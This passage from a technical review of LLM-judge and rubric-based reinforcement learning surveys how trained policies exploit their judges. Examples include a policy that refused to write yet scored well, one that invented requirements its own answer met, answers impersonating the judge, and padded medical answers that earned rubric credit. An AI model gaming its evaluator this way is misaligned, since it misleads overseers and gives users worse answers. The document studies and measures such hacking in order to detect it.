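| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

An 8-billion-parameter model that refused to write thus ranked above DeepSeek-R1 in creative writing, and well above GPT-4.1, which judged the answers. The policy trained with the pairwise judge used a somewhat different strategy, which included inventing extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's. Without the correction for style, this policy won 99.2% of the time in creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not reach this level on Arena-Hard. The researchers attributed this to differences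 between the starting models.

### Errors that the judge and the evaluator share

A reference judge reveals reward hacking only if it lacks the flaw that the policy exploits. Its scores then diverge from the training judge's, as they did with the non-reasoning judges. If both judges have the flaw, their scores rise together, and the hacking is indistinguishable from real improvement.

This changes how to interpret the findings about distillation and longer reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a small judge gets finer supervision from the reference judge's reasoning than from scores alone, and they may well be right. But a judge that has copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning has presumably copied some of its blind spots too, so a policy that learns to exploit the copy will also do well with the original. Under this explanation, policies trained against non-reasoning judges didn't get high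 reference scores because they learned to exploit flaws that the reference judge didn't share. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Some of the slow improvement before step 700 may have been real, but the study has no measure independent of language-model judges that would show it.

The closest study to a replication so far found the opposite ranking, which fits the second explanation rather well. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used online direct preference optimization, in which the policy writes two answers, the judge picks one, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but the judges that only named a winner produced the better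 policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average difference at the policies' peaks was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of the time.

Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on votes on Reddit stories, and it did not reason. So in both studies the winning judges were the ones most like the reference judge. At Meta and Yale they shared its style of reasoning, and here they did not reason either. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that this resemblance may explain their result. When they had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the non-reasoning judges' policies 42 times, little better than chance. Winning stories could also be poor in ways that the reference judge didn't penalise. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the non-reasoning judge's best policy began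 with the same line.

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning without distillation, and judges trained that way also failed in the Meta and Yale study.

### Judges from other model families

One remedy is to evaluate the policy with a judge from another developer. The Arena-Hard result was a weak test of this because OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 is the benchmark's other standard judge, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its scores are more reproducible.

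Different families do make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each of which 100 people had also answered. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, got a somewhat better figure, about 3.5 votes from ten judges, but found stronger correlations among the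 most accurate models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

These figures come from fixed answers, and training a policy against a judge can make the judge's verdicts less reliable. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen3 model judge its own answers to school mathematics problems and learn from the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. The policy had to answer without showing any working, which kept its accuracy low. Judges from other families also became more likely to accept its wrong answers, with the rate rising from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model and from 48% to 57% for a Llama model. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and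 Gemma all to accept an answer still passed 55% of the wrong ones. The Llama figures show that a judge from another family is still useful, but its approval is weak evidence of correctness once a policy has been optimised to look right.

### Human raters and known answers

People are unlikely to mistake a refusal for a good essay, and the Meta and Yale researchers discovered the problem by reading the answers. People's errors are also less correlated. By Kohli's measure, human raters were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions. But reading is slow, and it works best on failures as obvious as this one. Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach models to mislead human evaluators too. A letter to a landlord with an invented legal deadline may satisfy every reader who doesn't check the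 deadline.

Tasks with known answers avoid the need to trust anybody's opinion. Developers can train a policy against a judge that never sees the answer key, and then use the key to see what the policy has learned. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, did this with school mathematics problems and judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. These are the results for a policy with half a billion parameters, which got 33% of the test problems right at the start:

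| Judge | Answers accepted at the start | Answers accepted after 150 steps | Answers correct after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 58% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 88% | 30% |

Stronger judges within a family were harder to exploit, but none made the 1.5-billion-parameter policy detectably better at mathematics. The judges don't wholly explain this, because training such a small model on the correct answers raised accuracy by about 5 points, which wasn't a detectable gain either. The judges sometimes accepted very simple mistakes. The 7B judge passed a solution that correctly reached 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

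*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports behaviour closer to that seen at Meta and Yale, on problems where the researchers could measure accuracy. With an ordinary language-model judge, reward rose as accuracy fell, and the policy began inserting comments that impersonated the judge. When a second model argued against the policy's answers, the judge's accuracy stayed stable.

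When a problem has a definite answer, the judge can also solve it first, as RM-R1 does. Zhou found that a judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was instructed to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. This safeguard has no obvious equivalent for tasks without a definite answer, such as writing a condolence letter. Tests with known answers have the same limitation, since a policy could pass all of them and still refuse to write the letter.

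## Choosing criteria and evaluators for each query

DeepSeek-GRM adapts to each query by writing new principles every time it judges. Developers can also use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge scores one by one. People can inspect and edit the rubric before spending computing time on it. A third option is to choose an evaluator for each query.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A language model, the generator, reads the query and writes the criteria. Each criterion describes a merit, with a positive weight, or a fault, with a negative one. The judge then decides whether the answer fits each description. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer fits it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

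$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j c_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}.$$

Suppose a tenant wants a letter asking for a deposit back. The rubric gives 5 points for stating the legal deadline correctly and 3 for naming a next step. Insulting the landlord has a weight of −2, which means a letter earns 2 points for avoiding it. A polite letter with the right deadline but no next step earns 5 + 2 of the 10 possible points, so its reward is 7/10. The same letter with an insult would get 5/10.

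For a given query, this formula only shifts and rescales the plain sum of the signed weights. GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes, so the formula and the plain sum give identical advantages.

Gunjal and colleagues get the same rewards by rewording each fault as something to avoid and giving it a positive weight. But their published instructions have the generator begin each fault with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". If a judge marked "Does not mention the risks" as true and the program then added the weight, the policy would earn reward for leaving the risks out.

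### Rubrics written before training

*Rubrics as Rewards* keeps the rubric for each query fixed throughout training. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Given a reference answer to each question, the models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

Each rubric was used in two ways. In the explicit version, a program applied the weighted sum. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

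One of the medical examples shows a weakness of the weighted sum. The question is how much bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. An answer that applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's data and then recommends all 780 at once would still earn about a third of the available points. In the implicit version, a judge gives a single score and could treat the dose as decisive. This version did better overall.

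The policies were Qwen2.5-7B models trained with GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, than a policy trained on 1-to-10 scores without a rubric. It scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may have benefited there from judging errors it had learned to exploit. The GPQA-Diamond result depends much less on a judge.

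The rubric generators had seen reference answers, but the judge in that baseline had not. A further experiment on HealthBench questions separates the two advantages:

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
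| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer gave about two-thirds as much improvement as the best rubrics. Rubrics written without a reference answer did about as well as showing the judge the answer, so they may help with queries that have none.

Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the faults left it at 37.2. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9, so using more criteria seems to have helped more than weighting them carefully.

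### Learning to score one answer from pairs

A rubric written in advance can't account for an unexpected answer. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan et al., 2025) trains a judge that starts from fixed criteria for the type of task and generates more for each case. The judge scores one answer at a time, which suits GRPO, but is trained on ordinary preference pairs.

During the judge's training, it scores the preferred answer and the rejected answer several times each. Let $s_i^c$ be one score for the preferred answer and $\bar s^r$ the average score for the rejected one. The reward for that judgement is

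$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1.4 & \text{if } s_i^c - \bar s^r > 2, \\ 1.2 & \text{if } 0 < s_i^c - \bar s^r \le 2, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the rejected answer averages 6, a judgement that gives the preferred answer 9 gets a reward of 1.4, one that gives it 7 gets 1.2, and one that gives it 5 gets nothing. Judgements of the rejected answer are rewarded in the same way for scoring it below the preferred answer's average. This works without anyone having to define what a score of 7 means. The small bonus for a wide margin turned out to be important. When the researchers instead gave a constant reward of 1.3 for any positive margin, the 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training.

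They then used this judge, built on Qwen3-8B, to train policies with GRPO. They compared it with Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, a public scalar reward model, and with two methods that need no reward model, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). They tested the policies on IFEval and on InfoBench, which grades each requirement of an instruction separately.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, InfoBench | Qwen3-14B, IFEval | Qwen3-14B, InfoBench |
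|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 66.7 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.4 | 71.8 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| GRPO with Skywork | 46.7 | 78.7 | 89.8 | 87.8 |
| GRPO with PaTaRM | 49.2 | 84.3 | 90.9 | 89.2 |

PaTaRM did best throughout, including on IFEval, which uses a program rather than a model to check responses. But PaTaRM and both policies are Qwen models, while Skywork's reward model is based on Llama. Given what Malik and colleagues found about mismatched base models, part of PaTaRM's advantage may come from sharing a model family with the policies.

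Jian and colleagues trained a scalar model on the same base and data as PaTaRM. It would have been a fairer baseline, but they used it only to choose the best of eight answers. PaTaRM's choices were clearly better when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but the two 8-billion-parameter judges performed almost equally well when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench, 86.3 to 84.3, but 8.4 points lower on RMBench, which tests whether a judge can ignore style.

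These results are weak evidence for adaptive criteria in particular. On RewardBench, fixed criteria alone scored 80.4, generated criteria alone 81.2, and the combination 81.4. The researchers did not train policies with either fixed or generated criteria alone. The judge also generates criteria separately for each answer, so it may score two answers to the same query by different standards, and GRPO would still compare those scores.

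### Criteria from the difference between two answers

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a new rubric for every pair of answers. The judge, an unmodified Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, lists how the two answers differ, then writes weighted criteria about those differences. A fixed guideline, called a meta-rubric, sets out what the judge should prioritise and which faults are unacceptable. The developers refined this guideline before training by testing edits on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs.

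For each criterion, the judge gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). A program then takes the weighted average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose two letters about a deposit are compared on the accuracy of the deadline (weight 5), the clarity of the request (weight 3) and tone (weight 2). If the first letter is much better on the deadline (+2), equal on the request (0) and slightly worse in tone (−1), its score is (5×2 + 3×0 − 2×1)/10, or 0.8.

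The system picks one answer in a group at random as an anchor and compares the others only with it, which avoids comparing every pair. However, each comparison has its own rubric. If the answers are letters, one might score 0.8 for beating the anchor on accuracy and another 0.8 for beating it on warmth. GRPO then treats the two letters as equally good, although the judge never compared them with each other.

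The reward also includes points for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, describes work that used a similar mixture, with answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones. In that work, the mixture beat either kind of reward alone.

Jia and colleagues trained an in-house policy with 235 billion parameters, changing only the reward:

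| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | Open Rubric System |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging creative writing) | 43.8 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 71.3 |

JudgeMark-v2 accounts for most of the 2.9-point gain, and without it the average gain is about 1 point. So the policy mainly improved at judging writing, which is a different skill from writing well. A version that scored each answer separately under the same guideline averaged 69.4, which suggests that comparing answers directly contributed more than the guideline did. These results come from one policy, and the paper doesn't identify the scalar reward model.

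The judge ran on 128 processors, and scoring took 45% of each training step, longer than the policy took to write its answers. The 149-step run took about 123 hours.

### Choosing the evaluator

A rubric changes the instructions to a judge, but some queries need a different kind of evaluator. Code, for instance, should be tested by running it, and a specialised model may be better at scoring translations. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to choose a reward tool for each query from a library that starts with one general scalar reward model. If nothing in the library suits a query, GPT-5 either searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a small reward model or writes a checking program. The new tool is added to the library if it passes an automatic inspection.

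Different tools may score on different scales, but this causes little trouble in GRPO as long as the same tool scores every answer to a query.

To test the selection step, the researchers had a language model choose among 50 public reward models for each of 400 prompts from RewardBench 2. With GPT-5.1 choosing, the selected models were right on 90.44% of the prompts. The best single model was right on 87.19%, or about 13 fewer prompts. Random selection gave 78.39%, and a selector that always found a correct model when one existed would have reached 93.47%. Averaging the scores of the two best models gave 87.44%, so choosing a model for each prompt worked better on this sample. The test doesn't measure how well the system chooses during policy training, when it has to select from tools that it found or wrote itself.

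The researchers trained two policies for 80 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. They graded mathematics with answer keys, code with unit tests, translation with a text-overlap measure and GPT-5, and chat with GPT-5 alone:

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, chat | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 69.0 | 29.1 | 71.7 |
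| Tools that people chose for each task | 33.6 | 63.9 | 44.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 71.3 | 45.9 | 78.3 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 67.0 | 47.2 | 74.8 |

RLAR had the highest average for both policies, while the best single scalar reward model reached only 31.7 with Llama and 35.1 with Qwen. On chat, however, training with GPT-5 produced a better policy than RLAR for both Llama and Qwen, and RLAR left the Llama policy slightly worse than before training. GPT-5 also graded the chat results, which favours the policies it trained. Even so, chat is the only one of the four tasks made up of general queries, and RLAR shows no advantage there.

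The relative gain of 61.9% for Qwen3-8B is also less impressive than it looks. Before training, the policy scored 32.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, whereas Jian and colleagues measured 89.8% for a model of the same name. GSM8K and another mathematics test account for well over half of the gain in the average score. Feng and colleagues report that policies trained with the scalar reward models fell to zero on GSM8K because they formatted their answers incorrectly. The policy probably learned from RLAR's checking programs to format its answers correctly, which is useful but isn't a large improvement in mathematical ability.

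A full training run with RLAR took 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU-hours, compared with about 120 million tokens and 288 GPU-hours with GPT-5 as the judge. Once a tool is in RLAR's library, scoring another answer with it doesn't require a large model. However, RLAR relies on the descriptions that accompany public reward models, and the researchers acknowledge that a misleading description could influence which model it chooses.

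The four designs differ in what can change while a policy trains:

| Design | Fixed | Adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards | The judge and each query's rubric | Criteria differ between queries |
| PaTaRM | The trained judge and general criteria for the task | Further criteria for each case |
| Open Rubric System | The judge and the guideline for writing criteria | Criteria and weights for each pair of answers |
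| RLAR | The router's model and each finished tool | The tool for each query, and the contents of the library |

### What makes a criterion useful

A generator can easily produce a long rubric that makes judging worse. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested this on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers. GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with criteria it had written from the question alone. When it saw eight sample answers before writing the criteria, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

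A useful criterion must be decidable, so that different judges would mark it the same way. "The response must be accurate" leaves the judge to work out what an accurate response would say. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" is better, but the judge still has to know the capital. "Mentions that the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" supplies the answer. Shen and colleagues also tell the generator to test one thing per criterion, because an answer can satisfy only one of two requirements joined by "and".

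The criterion must also separate the answers the judge is comparing. If a share $p$ of the answers meet it, its marks have a variance of $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when half the answers meet it, 0.09 when 90% do, and zero when all do. A condolence letter should mention the person who died, but if every letter in the group does, the policy learns nothing from that criterion. Shen and colleagues therefore check how many of the eight sample answers meet each criterion. If more than two do, they split it into two narrower ones and repeat the process.

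Jia and colleagues found the same thing with a different method. On RewardBench 2, their system scored 90.7% when the judge listed the differences between two answers before writing criteria, 88.9% when it saw both answers but wrote the criteria without listing their differences, and 86.2% when it wrote the criteria from the query alone.

Splitting criteria has diminishing returns if the new ones overlap. Shen and colleagues derive a bound on the judge's error rate. If the criteria are equally informative, equally weighted and equally correlated, the bound depends on the equivalent number of independent criteria, which follows the formula Kohli uses for panels of judges. With a correlation of 0.3, seven criteria are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to only 3.0. Their method removes near-duplicates and gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree. The full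 procedure raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 73.3%.

Some of that improvement may have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote half of the sample answers. When GPT-4o wrote them all, accuracy fell to 62.3%. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, so criteria based on a stronger model's answers may include some of that model's knowledge.

Training with the refined rubrics also produced better policies. Shen and colleagues used about 4,000 real chatbot prompts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. On BiGGen Bench, a broad test of open-ended tasks, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 77.9 to 82.8, compared with 79.2 using unrefined rubrics and 78.5 using a judge without rubrics. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 67.0 to 71.1, but fell slightly with the other two rewards. On difficult HealthBench questions, both policies scored about 2 points higher when trained with refined rubrics than with unrefined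 ones. Both tests grade answers against written criteria, which may favour policies trained that way.

Finally, a criterion must be relevant to what the user wants, and a search for criteria that separate answers can produce irrelevant ones. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a sales email that is as short as possible and focuses on the money a faster website would bring in. The first rubric has seven sensible criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on unnecessary technical detail. The refined rubric has 30 criteria, including ones that call for an analogy, a case study, a free audit, statistics and the names of specific technologies, and two about search rankings.

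These criteria are mostly decidable, and they would distinguish a plain email from an elaborate one. But the rubric no longer includes the word limit, and conciseness is now one of 30 criteria. The method checks relevance by discarding criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and the researchers warn that this can fail when people prefer brevity. A policy trained on this rubric could earn most of its reward by adding material to an email that the user wanted to be short.

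## How policies exploit a fixed rubric

A poor answer can earn a high rubric score either because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the answer meets the criteria but fails in a way the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

The Scale AI researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B policies on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own fixed rubric. In each subject, they trained one policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another, with the same setup otherwise, against a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the policies' answers against the same rubrics. If the training judge marks a criterion as met and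 the panel disagrees, the error is the judge's. To look for faults in the rubrics, the same three models also compared answers without seeing a rubric.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

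$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N^{(t)}_{i,k}\, J^{(t)}_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N^{(t)}_{i,k}}.$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$, $N^{(t)}_{i,k}$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits that criterion at checkpoint $t$, and $J^{(t)}_{i,k}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%.

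| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak medical judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

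The exploitation rate covers only new credit, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the total reward is false. The panel's score for the 7B medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The exploitation rate may have climbed partly because the policy was running out of real improvements to make. Because answers vary between checkpoints, the policy can also lose credit for a criterion and later regain it, and the regained credit counts as new.

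The loss is clearer on HealthBench, where the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

Language models sorted 53,447 false credits by cause, and three causes were about equally common. If a criterion for a tenant's letter asks for the legal deadline and the penalty for missing it, a judge may give full credit for the deadline alone (36.0% of cases), treat a hint at the penalty as if the letter had stated it (34.6%), or accept a general remark about tenants' rights in place of the penalty (29.4%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes had nearly the same shares for both models. Judges gave partial answers full credit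 even though their instructions told them to require every part of a criterion.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether judges still give credit when the required content is missing. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had received credit, deleting whatever met the criterion and leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the rubric requires the answer to ask where a patient lives, and the judge marks the criterion as met even though the answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions.

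Over-scoring a single answer can reverse the direction of a GRPO update. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, so the last has an advantage of about −1.41. If the judge wrongly adds 0.2 to its reward, its advantage becomes +1, and the two middle answers drop from 0 to −1. The update then makes the worst answer more likely and two better ones less likely.

The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' verdicts on single criteria with those of medical and science experts, and the members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel with a score of about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. These two judges differed by four to six points on fixed answers, but policies could exploit one far more than the other.

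### What the rubric leaves out

The researchers then compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the model it had started from. When the three panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the policy had got worse:

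| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. Across 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require an answer to contain something, and only 8.6% to criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid something. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more criteria of the first kind contained more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false hardly varied. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

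An imbalance like this is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or go off topic.

The judges without a rubric still followed instructions that counted against long answers. They had to give the lowest mark for factual correctness to any answer with five or more false claims, whatever its length, and rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These rules are reasonable for medical advice, though some patients might prefer the fuller answer. The experiment also has only one training run per setting, and no person rated whole answers.

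Judge error accounts for part of the loss of overall quality. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one cut that loss, as measured by the rubric-free ratings, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the original model still won most comparisons, even in science.

On HealthBench's questions, the overall rating of the strong judge's medical policy fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers suggest that HealthBench's more balanced criteria may explain why the effects were weaker there. But the criteria can't explain this small drop, because the policy never trained on them and the judges never saw them. Length is a more likely explanation, since answers to these questions became only 1.7 times as long.

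*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal with Qwen3-4B. After training on medical rubrics, the policy's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-agreed criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Shortening the policies' answers by 42% did not restore the score, so length can't fully explain the drop.

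Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine. But they almost always preferred the trained policy in creative writing, and leaned toward it in dialogue, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse overall. The risk may be greater in medicine, where one buried or missing instruction can outweigh many small merits.

### Knowing when to stop

Running a panel of three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubric.

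At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's own prompt and sample $K = 10$ answers to each of $N$ test queries. They then measure how likely the same policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it. Let $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ be an answer's average log-probability per token with the rubric in the prompt and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ the average without it. The gap is

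$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j})\Big],$$

where $o_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th answer to query $i$. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. It moves towards zero as the policy comes to write unprompted what it would write if it could see the rubric. When it stops closing, the policy has stopped learning to meet the criteria, even if the judge's scores are still rising.

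In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and their peaks were within 100 steps of each other. The weak judges' scores kept rising until the end or very near it, so they were not useful as a warning. The gap worked as a stopping signal, although there was little loss to prevent in these runs. Among the medical policies trained with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training judge's score was highest.

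It also doesn't measure what the rubric omits. A policy could close the gap completely by learning everything in a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, but the panel disliked the resulting policy when it judged without the rubric.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has, so it is hard to say when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by planting a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, gives the policy the reward

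$$J_{\text{biased}} = J + \alpha b,$$

where $J$ is an ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the main runs, $\alpha$ was 0.5. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received only the total, but the researchers could follow each part.

The researchers planted four biases, which favoured particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise, and a rigid format. They tested each on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests instruction following. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where both the average bonus and the favoured feature's frequency in high-scoring answers passed set thresholds. Because these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result.

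| Prompts | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both, and a lower value means it was more common in bad ones. Hacking began late when the ratio was low. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rest of the reward does little to reinforce a feature found mostly in bad answers, so the policy takes longer to learn to exploit it. The pattern is fairly consistent, but six runs are too few to establish this explanation.

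The other two combinations, warm closings on VerInstruct and the rigid format on HealthBench, never led to hacking. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare there for the policy to discover them. A run without hacking may therefore mean only that the policy hasn't yet found the judge's weakness.

Once hacking began, most features spread quickly, but the rigid format spread slowly, probably because it was hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. Even when asked for it directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing $\alpha$ hardly affected how fast the format spread.

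The damage was easy to miss on some tests. With self-praise planted in the VerInstruct run, the policy's IFBench score fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its Arena-Hard score barely changed, going from 10.3 before training to 10.5.

The researchers also built an agent that looks for the onset of hacking in training logs, without access to the separate bonus. Its estimate was within 16 steps of the onset in five runs and 82 steps late in the rigid-format run, and it cost about five cents per run. Monitors that examined each sampled step on its own missed three of the six. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

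### Dropping criteria at random

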